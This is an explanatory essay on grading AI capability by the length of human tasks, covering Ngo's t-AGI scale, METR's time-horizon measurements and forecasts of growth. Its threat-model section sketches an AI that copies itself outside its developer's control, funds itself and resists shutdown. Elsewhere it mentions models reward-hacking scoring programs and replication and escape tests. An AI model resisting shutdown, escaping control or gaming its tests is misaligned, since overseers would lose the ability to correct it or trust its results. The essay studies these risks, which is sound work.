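# Task length as a measure of the AI capabilities that misalignment threats require

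## Why capability is graded by the length of human tasks

Researchers who study AI risk often describe an AI system's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, meaning the time a skilled person would need to do them. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed a scale of such lengths in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has measured systems on a version of this scale since 2025. Task length matters for safety because every detailed story of an AI catastrophe involves systems that can do certain difficult things, and people want to know how close current systems are to doing them.

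Most of these stories start from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. A customer-service program that closes complaints without solving them, because its training rewarded closing them, is misaligned in a small way. The larger fears are takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, and disempowerment, in which humans lose the ability to steer events. Disempowerment can happen suddenly, through a takeover, or gradually, as people hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back.

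A threat model describes, step by step, how AI could cause a catastrophe. In one common example, a system copies itself to computers outside its developer's control, earns money to keep running there, and resists being shut down. Each step requires some ability, such as getting out of a secured network or adapting a plan when part of it fails. These abilities are the threat model's prerequisites. A system that lacks any of them can't complete the scenario, whatever its goals. Even with all of them, it might not cause a catastrophe, because it would also need goals that lead it to do so and an opportunity that nobody has blocked.

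Anyone who says a danger requires AI of a certain level should also say how to tell whether a system has reached it. Otherwise, two people can agree on every step of a threat model and still disagree by decades about when to worry, with no observation that would settle the matter. This matters in practice because, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) notes, many leading AI developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide what safeguards a system needs. One of METR's aims, according to its *Progress Report* (2025), is better prediction of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control.

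Funders also need estimates of when world-changing AI could arrive. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that if she had found no plausible story for its arrival within 30 years, her organisation would have leaned towards work that takes longer to produce results, such as work with high-school students. It would also have had less reason to talk to the machine learning researchers working at the time.

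### What a duration offers

Some misalignment threat models might begin to apply well before AI reaches the obvious capability threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people usually describe as a program that can do everything a human can do, as well as a human can. Ngo (2023) argued in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that a yes-or-no threshold becomes less suitable as systems get closer to it, and preferred a continuous spectrum.

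Cotra's own target, "transformative AI", has a different weakness. She defined it as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. This captures what a funder cares about, but nobody can tell by inspecting a system how much it will affect growth, and Cotra granted on AXRP that the definition lacks concreteness.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a score, can be run on today's systems, but Kwa and colleagues, whose paper introduced METR's measurement, list several problems with the scores. Benchmarks often consist of artificial problems instead of work that anyone would pay for. Test-makers often pick questions because current models fail them, which skews the comparison with people. Models also soon score near the maximum, after which the test cannot separate a good model from a better one,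 so there is no common measure for systems as far apart as GPT-2, released in 2019, and Claude 3.7, released in 2025. And a non-specialist who sees a score rise from 60% to 70% learns very little about what the newer system can do that the older one could not.

Human time is a single scale, from seconds to years, that people already understand intuitively. The METR tasks range from ones such as spotting which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a file of commands), which takes a person three seconds, to specialist programming that takes a full day or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, though she had joined METR by then and so was not a neutral judge.

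For threat models, the bigger advantage of task length is that it can measure both what a threat requires and what a model can do. A security specialist can roughly estimate how many days a skilled intruder would need to get through a company's network, and a tester can estimate how many hours of human work a model can handle. There is no comparable way to express the difficulty of a break-in as an exam score.

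Task length is an odd measure of ability, and for people it would be a poor one. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, points out that teenagers publish fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play, and that length alone does not make them geniuses. A poor programmer writes bad programs whether they are short or long. People usually do better on a hard task when they get more time, whereas AI systems have tended to level off on tasks beyond their range, and extra time does not help. Kwa and colleagues found a matching pattern across the models they tested, with success rates falling steadily as the time humans needed for a task rose.

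Task duration measures difficulty because of how current AI systems happen to fail, and that could change. Kwa and colleagues note that a future AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon, at which point the scale would no longer distinguish between systems.

### Three meanings of "long"

MIT Technology Review wrote that people often misinterpret METR's best-known chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The first misreading listed in METR (2026), a note by one of the original paper's main authors, is that the time horizon measures how long an AI can work on its own. Much of the confusion arises because "long" can refer to three different quantities.

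- Human time is how long a skilled person would take to do the task. If an accountant would need six hours for this return, it is a six-hour task, no matter who or what does it.
- Running time is how long the AI system spends working. It might get through those six hours' worth of work in twenty minutes.
- Calendar span is the stretch over which the system pursues the goal. A bank statement arrives in February, an employer sends a corrected form in March, and the family files in April, so the system has to keep hold of the job for about three months.

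METR's "time horizon" for an AI is the time humans take to complete tasks that the AI is predicted to succeed at with a stated rate, 50% unless otherwise specified. METR describes it as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace at that success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group posts its results, explains that AI systems tend to be several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. AI systems can also be much slower than people. The AI Futures Project post describes Anthropic's Claude wandering for hours through Pokémon levels that a person could finish in minutes. A company that announces that its system worked for thirty hours without stopping has therefore said little about the system's time horizon.

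A long task, in METR's sense, is a single piece of work that nobody could trivially split, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Repeating a task does not make it longer. A system that prepares a thousand six-hour tax returns has done a six-hour task a thousand times, and METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems the same way.

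Calendar span is harder to connect to the measurements, and some threat models depend heavily on it. A system that waits a year for a chance to act might need only a few hours of skilled work when the chance comes. Ngo seems to have been thinking of calendar span when he predicted that, at the end of 2025, the best humans would still be better at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days".

For big projects, human time and calendar span grow together, because a month's work takes a person at least a month. Even then, it is unclear whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or could do the whole project with no feedback. METR says this question has no right answer, because none of its tasks involves back-and-forth with a human.

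Kwa and colleagues measure task length in working hours. They count a month as about 167 hours, because people cannot work around the clock. A 24-hour task is therefore three eight-hour workdays.

### From training cost to task length

The earliest discussion of horizons that the AI Futures Project knows of is in Cotra (2020), *Draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra's "effective horizon length" is a different quantity from METR's time horizon, despite the similar name.

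Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford the computing power to train a transformative model. She explained on AXRP that she started with the human brain, whose computing power her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put at very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) per second. She guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would have to be about ten times larger than that. She then had to estimate how much computation training a model of that size would take.

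Cotra's calculation used the effective horizon length, which is the amount of data a model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model has improved or worsened its performance. She measured it in subjective seconds, roughly the time that passes for the model. Training consists of many small changes, so the whole run takes more computation if each change needs a lot of data to evaluate. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback immediately, while a model that founds companies might wait years for it. Noisy feedback and rare but important cases also lengthen the horizon. In the versions of the calculation that started from a model of about brain size, training took between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>38</sup> operations.

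Effective horizon length thus describes how a system learns, and it can differ from the time a person takes to do the task. Choosing whom to hire may take an afternoon of interviews, but the employer finds out over the following year whether the choice was good. A long mathematical proof may take weeks to write in a language that lets a computer check each line in seconds.

The two quantities would move together if a system could become good at long tasks only by practising them. A commenter under Ngo's post traced a disagreement about how much computation training would need to this point. The commenter understood Cotra and others to believe that training would need roughly 10<sup>36</sup> operations, because it would have to include a lot of work on long tasks. The commenter's own estimate was about 10<sup>29</sup>, because they thought training on shorter tasks, with a little fine-tuning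 on longer ones, would be enough.

Ngo drew on Cotra's report when he set out his own scale. He thought long tasks were hard for AI partly because training on them takes much more computation. But his scale grades systems only by their results. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are each given time t. The levels run from one second to one year.

Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the proposal and made a narrower version of it measurable by timing skilled people on mostly software tasks, then testing AI models on the same tasks. They were concerned with danger as well as economics. They chose one month of human work as the level to forecast, partly because of what Ngo had written about 1-month AGI, and said they could not rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, might be capable of catastrophic harm. They also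 warned that a system with a one-month horizon on software tasks is not necessarily a 1-month AGI, which would have to beat experts across most kinds of thinking.

In March 2026, Cotra gave the task-length estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

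It is even less clear what a figure like 12 hours implies about danger. The AI Futures Project asked forecasters what time horizon an AI would need to program as well as the best humans, a milestone that the group expects to set off very rapid AI progress. One forecaster gave an 80% range from 16 hours to two working years. Eli Lifland, the group's own forecaster, put his 80th percentile at 1,200 years because he was unsure how well METR's tasks represent real work. He thought an AI might need an enormous horizon on those tasks to handle a few months of real work. Both men used the same unit and the same chart, so they disagreed about whether the length of task an AI can complete tracks the abilities that the dangerous scenarios require.

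## The t-AGI ladder

Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a t-AGI as a system that beats "most human experts who are given time t" on "most cognitive tasks". A 1-hour AGI, for example, beats most experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert has an hour. Ngo wanted the scale to cover thinking in general, whereas METR measures time horizons mainly on software tasks.

A t-AGI has to beat experts at "most cognitive tasks", so a program that only plays chess isn't a t-AGI for any t, however well it plays. But a t-AGI can still be weak at some tasks. Suppose there were only five kinds of cognitive task, and a system could beat experts who had up to ten seconds to judge a physical situation, five minutes to plan a party, an hour to give legal advice, a day to translate a text or a month to write a program. It would be a 1-hour AGI, because it beats experts who have an hour at three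 of the five tasks: law, translation and programming. The level is roughly the median of the system's limits, so even a much better result in programming would not raise it.

A commenter under Ngo's post asked how to classify a system this uneven and noted that the answer depends on what counts as a cognitive task. The post has no list of tasks or method for sampling them.

Ngo compared AI with experts because laypeople have little experience of most tasks. Saying that a program beats most humans at chess, for example, means little when most humans barely play. He doubted that the exact cut-off among experts would matter much. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who replied to the post, objected that an expert's one-second answer can depend on years of study.

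Only the human has a time limit. Ngo told Byrnes that this was the whole point of the framework. He also left out the number of copies of the AI running. He thought a principled version might count the fraction of the world's computing power a system needs, but he expected this to matter little, because a system usually either can't do a task at all or can do it with a negligible share.

### From one second to one year

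Ngo illustrated six levels with work that he thought a system at each level would have to do better than people.

- One second: answering trivia questions, recognising objects in pictures, telling whether a sentence is grammatical, or knowing what happens when someone pushes a string.
- One minute: answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, justifying an opinion, or blurring an image in Photoshop.
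- One hour: sitting exams, writing blog posts, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions, doing therapy, or learning the rules of a new game.
- One day: negotiating business deals, developing new apps, running experiments, reviewing scientific papers, summarising books, or getting good at a new game.
- One month: founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing an operating system, mastering a new field, or making a scientific discovery.
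- One year: basically everything.

He stopped at a year because he thought people could almost always split longer projects into parts. One commenter objected that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes more than a year. A system that could work in every existing profession but could not learn a new one would still leave work for humans.

These levels compare a system with individual experts. For systems that surpass them, Ngo defined a (t,n)-AGI as one that beats any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. He expected to need this definition early, because he thought the first 100-minute AGIs, for example, would be far better than any human at one-minute tasks. The standard is higher even when n is one, since a (1 hour, 1)-AGI has to beat the best person in the world, while a 1-hour AGI only has to beat most experts.

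Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working together for a year. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure this, since eight billion people can't collaborate on a test. Nobody could measure it directly, but researchers could test smaller groups.

### Why longer tasks should be harder

Ngo's scale is useful only if longer tasks are harder for AI systems, and he had several reasons to expect this. He thought that staying coherent over time was very difficult. This means sticking to a goal and keeping track of what one has already done, and humans still struggle with it even though he assumed that evolution had selected strongly for it. One commenter doubted that assumption, arguing that evolution may have favoured lasting attachments and habits rather than long abstract plans. Humans have had abstract thought for only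 about 50,000 years, which may be too short for us to have become good at such plans. If so, our trouble with long projects is weak evidence that they are difficult for a machine.

The performance of AI systems is better evidence. Their success rates fall as tasks get longer, but not evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's tasks without assuming a steady relationship between length and difficulty. Difficulty rose with length over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. If coherence were the main obstacle, a half-hour task should have been clearly harder than a two-minute one. AI systems have since become much better at staying with a goal. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over several months.

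Ngo also argued that models would drift further from their training data the longer they worked on a task. This matters because language models do best in situations that resemble their training. Late in a programming project, a model works with code shaped by its own earlier choices and mistakes, and no text on the internet closely resembles that code.

Developers have since added such situations to training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, so the model practises handling the results of its own actions. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reported that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Ngo's argument about drift therefore still seems right for work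 that developers can't easily train on, but that work can be short or long.

His argument about the resources that long training attempts need has lost more of its force. Long attempts use more computation, as Cotra had modelled, and take more real time, so developers can collect fewer of them. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of Cotra's forecast, found that it was badly wrong about algorithmic progress, the improvements that let developers get the same performance from less computation. Cotra wrote in the original report that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Real time has also been less of a constraint, because models usually work several times faster than people and developers can run many attempts at once. Neither helps much when an attempt has to wait for a cell culture to grow or a customer to reply.

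Ngo mentioned that existing model designs might be bad at long tasks too, but he put little weight on this and expected researchers to fix it.

### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo came up with the framework two years before he published it. He thought it had described events well in that time, but admitted he would not have shared it if he had changed his mind. His predictions are a fairer test. He listed things he thought neural networks would, more likely than not, be able to do by the end of 2025. He expected most of them within about two years, but allowed nine more months because other people would apply different standards.

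He was right that AI would design, code and distribute whole apps, except the most complex ones. He was probably right that AIs sharing a complex task would cooperate without special training in teamwork. He was probably also right that AI would be able to pass the autonomous replication tests that the Alignment Research Center ran on GPT-4, but would still be unable to escape from secure servers. By then, the centre's testing team had become METR and moved on to harder tasks.

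He was too optimistic about creative work, predicting award-winning short stories, publishable 50,000-word books and coherent five-minute films. The closest example of such a book in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025*, another forecaster's review, is *Death of an Author*, a 2023 novella supposedly at least 95% written by ChatGPT, which New Scientist called "not awful". Films were further from what he predicted. Even in August 2026, a search for four-minute videos with two characters and a plot, made from a one-paragraph prompt, found only simpler scenes.

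Ngo also predicted that AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. This was wrong, because AI agents in 2025 still got stuck on ordinary websites and forms.

Several of his predictions are hard to score. There is no agreed way to compare AI with people at peer review, at writing plans for many kinds of business, or at situational awareness, which for an AI includes knowing that it is a neural network and how its actions affect the world. He also expected 5% of American adults to report repeated romantic or sexual interactions with a chatbot, but surveys define such interactions too differently to show whether he was right.

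Ngo's other list, of things that the best humans would still do better, was right on all four items: writing novels, pursuing a plan robustly over several days, making scientific breakthroughs, and typical manual labour. The longest time horizon in the January 2026 estimates from METR (2026) was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, well short of a working day. In mathematics, Ngo expected AI to have proved at least one new theorem by then but to remain behind the best people. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* marked as false a more ambitious forecast, that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

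Taylor found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI, although people who make bold short-term predictions tend to expect rapid progress. Ngo's record fits this pattern, since his mistaken predictions all overestimated what AI would be able to do.

In 2026, the human advantage in mathematics shrank quickly. By August, AI agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where no leading model had solved the hardest problem a year earlier. On multi-day plans, how much the human advantage has changed depends on the kind of work. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers. But by August nobody had publicly documented an AI organising a typical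 100-guest wedding from start to finish.

### A steady rise or an accelerating one

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted in a reply to Ngo's post that anything AI could not do by the end of 2025 would be possible by the end of 2027, except perhaps manual labour. He asked Ngo when AI would be able to pursue goals coherently over several days.

Ngo gave an answer he called very haphazard. He took existing systems to be 1-second AGIs, rounded a day to 10,000 seconds, and guessed that t would grow tenfold every 1.5 years. Coherence over several days would then be six or seven years away. He said a few careful case studies could persuade him to double or halve the 1.5 years.

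Kokotajlo thought that growth would start slowly and then accelerate. He wrote out both forecasts, filling in Ngo's side as he understood it.

| Year | Ngo's forecast, as Kokotajlo understood it | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| 2024 | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2025 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 2026 | 100 seconds | 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) |
| 2027 | 500 seconds | infinite ("singularity") |
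| 2029 | 10,000 seconds | |
| 2032 | 1,000,000 seconds | |

Kokotajlo, the commenter who disagreed with Cotra about how much computation training would need, gave two reasons for the acceleration. First, he thought that a 2,000-second system, meaning one that can do nearly every intellectual task of that length or less, would need only a little more training to handle much longer tasks. That standard is much more demanding than success on a few 2,000-second tasks. Second, he expected such systems to do much of the work of AI research, so that each increase in t would bring the next one sooner.

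Kokotajlo thought Ngo would measure the growth rate and assume it would continue for years, while he himself would use the same rate to guess how long was left before the process "goes critical". He regretted that their forecasts would hardly differ until it was almost too late to act.

On software tasks, growth has looked more like Kokotajlo's curve. METR estimates time horizons of 3.5 minutes for the version of GPT-4 released in March 2023, about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis of the January 2026 figures, put growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by the time it was written. Ngo's rate, equivalent to 4.6-fold a year, lies between the two. Kokotajlo later wrote that his comment seemed to be "holding up pretty well".

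But an acceleration can have causes other than the ones he gave. *METR Time Horizons* linked the faster pace to the growth of reinforcement learning, and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. A one-off boost from a new training method would bend the curve upwards even if AI did no AI research. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still roughly tenfold a year.

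Short stretches of data can also mislead. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. When a model reached about 12 hours within weeks, she judged her forecast much too conservative. But the horizon reported in November was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, although METR had by then added harder tasks.

There is now direct evidence for the feedback that Kokotajlo described. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and attributed most of the increase to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect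 that large by then.

They now expect 2027 to bring an AI researcher so capable that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo's 2023 table also reaches infinity in 2027, but his forecast was later for a time. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found some progress slower than the scenario had forecast, and gave 2029 as his median date for fully automating coding alone.

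### Four minutes or twenty-seven hours

At Ngo's rate, t grows tenfold every 1.5 years. About 3.6 years separate May 2023 and December 2026, which is 2.4 of these periods. Over that time, t would grow from one second to 10<sup>2.4</sup> seconds, or just over four minutes. The 27-hour horizon is almost 400 times as long, at 97,200 seconds compared with about 250.

Most of this gap existed at the start. Ngo's calculation began at one second, but GPT-4, from two months earlier, already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, or 210 seconds. Faster growth accounts for the remaining factor of slightly less than two. This division is rough because the 27 hours come from newer tasks, but METR's January estimates, which use one set of tasks throughout, give a similar result. In those estimates, the horizon grew about 90-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Ngo's rate would have given about 60-fold.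 His haphazard growth rate was therefore nearly right on average for software, although actual growth was slower at first and faster later.

The one-second starting point was partly the result of rounding down. Ngo wrote in the post that existing systems were close to being 1-minute AGIs. Starting from 60 seconds, his rate gives about four hours by December 2026, and the 27-hour figure is less than seven times that. He also wrote that 1-hour AGI was a couple of years away. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, is 60 minutes, so for software tasks alone he was almost exactly right.

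On this reading, rounding down accounts for a factor of 60 in the starting gap of 210, and the remaining factor of 3.5 could reflect the difference between software and most cognitive tasks. Even the 3.5 is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, about as large as the differences between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate was much more robust in the same analysis. Ngo's "close to 1-minute" was also an impression, since nobody had tested GPT-4 on a representative sample of mental work.

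The difference between software and other work could be much larger now. METR expects time horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's own data on research work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam found that the gap was widening. The 27 hours can't simply be divided by these ratios, because it was measured at 50% success, but they suggest that Ngo's t for today's systems is far below a day.

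Ngo told Byrnes that one-month tasks would become possible closer together than people would expect without his framework, though he had not claimed that every task of a given length would become possible at once. By August 2026, AI agents were making mathematical discoveries, which he had placed at the one-month level, but there was still no public record of an AI planning a child's birthday party for 20 guests from start to finish.

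## How a time horizon is measured

Ngo never listed the tasks that make up "most cognitive tasks", so nobody can work out an exact t for a real system. METR uses a fixed list of tasks, called a task suite. Kwa and colleagues, who put together the first suite, fitted a curve for each AI model relating its success rate on tasks to the time those tasks take humans. The model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve passes through 50%.

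### Tasks, people and runs

Each task has written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a scoring program. A task that takes a person about a minute is to find a simple fact from Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to write code for a graphics chip so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster and keeps all its functions.

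Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, even if the scoring program gives a grade. For most graded tasks, the pass mark is the target score that METR gave the people it timed. For seven open-ended machine learning problems, each rated at eight hours, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR uses the term "baseliners" for the people it times. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

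A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For attempts of one hour and four hours, that is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. This keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. The researchers had no human timings for 21 of the original tasks, so they estimated those times themselves. Critics have objected both to these estimates and to the exclusion of failed attempts.

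METR runs each AI model on the tasks inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, such as a command line, and returns the result of each action. Staff first choose and adjust the scaffold on a small, separate set of tasks so that the model doesn't fail for trivial reasons. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on every task. METR now does six runs per task, or roughly a thousand per model.

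Some apparent successes are false because a model can satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide which ones to rescore. A full evaluation, including this review and the restarts needed when tasks break or software crashes, takes at least one or two weeks.

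### The curve and its formula

A model's success rate doesn't drop from 100% to zero at a particular task length. It declines gradually, so METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for yes-or-no outcomes. The formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)</sup>)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR finds the h and β that best match each model's successes and failures. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

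Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon five times shorter, at 5.4 hours. The factor of five is assumed, but Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter in the models they tested. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so β times log₂ 5 must equal the natural logarithm of 4. β is therefore 1.386/2.322, or about 0.60, and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55.

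A 100-hour task is 1.89 doublings longer than the 27-hour horizon, so the odds of success are about 0.32 to 1, a 24% chance. The same curve gives about a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task and 17% on a 167-hour task, a month of work.

The 24% is the curve's prediction, and testing it would take many 100-hour tasks. Other curves can fit the shorter tasks about as well but give quite different predictions at 100 hours.

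A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on each one. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore leaves out a lot of what makes a task hard for a particular model.

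Similar tasks could also distort the fit. If a suite had nine variations on one puzzle, a model that happened to be good at that puzzle would score too well. Kwa and colleagues therefore group similar tasks into families and weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so the nine variations together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

### The original suite

The March 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three sources.

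- Software atomic actions (SWAA): 66 single steps of a software developer's work, taking one to 30 seconds.
- HCAST: 97 varied software tasks, taking from one minute to 30 hours.
- RE-Bench: the seven eight-hour machine learning problems.

Kwa and colleagues wrote the short tasks because models from before 2023 failed nearly everything longer. These tasks let them put GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, on the same chart as OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. However, success rates jump at the one-minute mark, where the short tasks end and HCAST begins.

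They then plotted the horizons against release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. The best-fitting line gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. As Nguyen and Fithian stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build in the exponential growth. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

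To get the confidence intervals, the researchers resampled their data 10,000 times, drawing task families, then tasks within them, then runs, and recalculated the results each time. The intervals for individual models were wide because tasks that take people equally long vary greatly in difficulty for an AI.

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. If a suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too high by a similar factor, which raises the trend line on a log scale without changing its slope. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

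But the growth rate depends on the kind of task and the period. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks from public software projects, compared with 143 days on their own suite for models from 2024. They suspected that the human completion times for SWE-bench, which assume an engineer who already knows the code, were too low for the easier tasks. Growth would then look faster than it was, because early models would look less capable than they were.

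"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also examines a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1, released about a year later, did this in only two of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's, although o1 was failing on harder tasks. Recovering from mistakes is one of the abilities a system would need to keep running outside its developer's control, so the drop in repeated actions is more relevant to threat models than a better memory for programming commands would be.

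### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR released a second version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

METR also moved the tests to different software, and ran five models on the old tasks with both systems to check the effect. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. The uncertainty intervals were wide enough that most of this could be chance, but GPT-4o and o3 did score significantly better with the old software, so a time horizon depends partly on the scaffold around the model.

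The new suite left the long-run growth rate unchanged but made recent growth look faster.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time of 196 days for the original suite differs from the paper's 207 days because METR had added later models. Time Horizon 1.1 gives the same figure partly because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The Newsroom America article gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, which is close to the rate since 2023, but METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven months.

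Most of the change since 2023 comes from re-estimated horizons at either end of the period. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The models had not changed, so the choice of tasks accounts for some of the apparent acceleration.

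### How the suite ran out

To find the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has very little data on where the model's success rate falls to half. A few lucky or unlucky results can then move the estimate by many hours.

The original suite was bound to reach this point soon. The tasks that drove its estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Time Horizon 1.1 added tasks, which helped for a short while. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes on the original suite and from 170 to 729 minutes with the added tasks, so the ratio of its top to its bottom fell from 11.5 to 4.3.

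The interval widened again for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper bound was more than 12 times the lower. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The human times behind it were also weakly supported, since METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

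With so few hard tasks left, small decisions in the analysis also began to matter. METR had made a mistake in applying regularization, which adds a penalty to a fit to discourage extreme curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting the mistake in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

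On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In August, the chart still had no entries for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR has limited staff and doesn't promise to test every model, so the gaps aren't necessarily due to its task suite. Even so, for about half a year METR's chart didn't show how much the best public models were improving.

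### The November 2026 tasks

The 27-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time both come from results that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 for a harder set of checkable tasks. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on the coding and optimisation tasks. The update also included a few tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on those.

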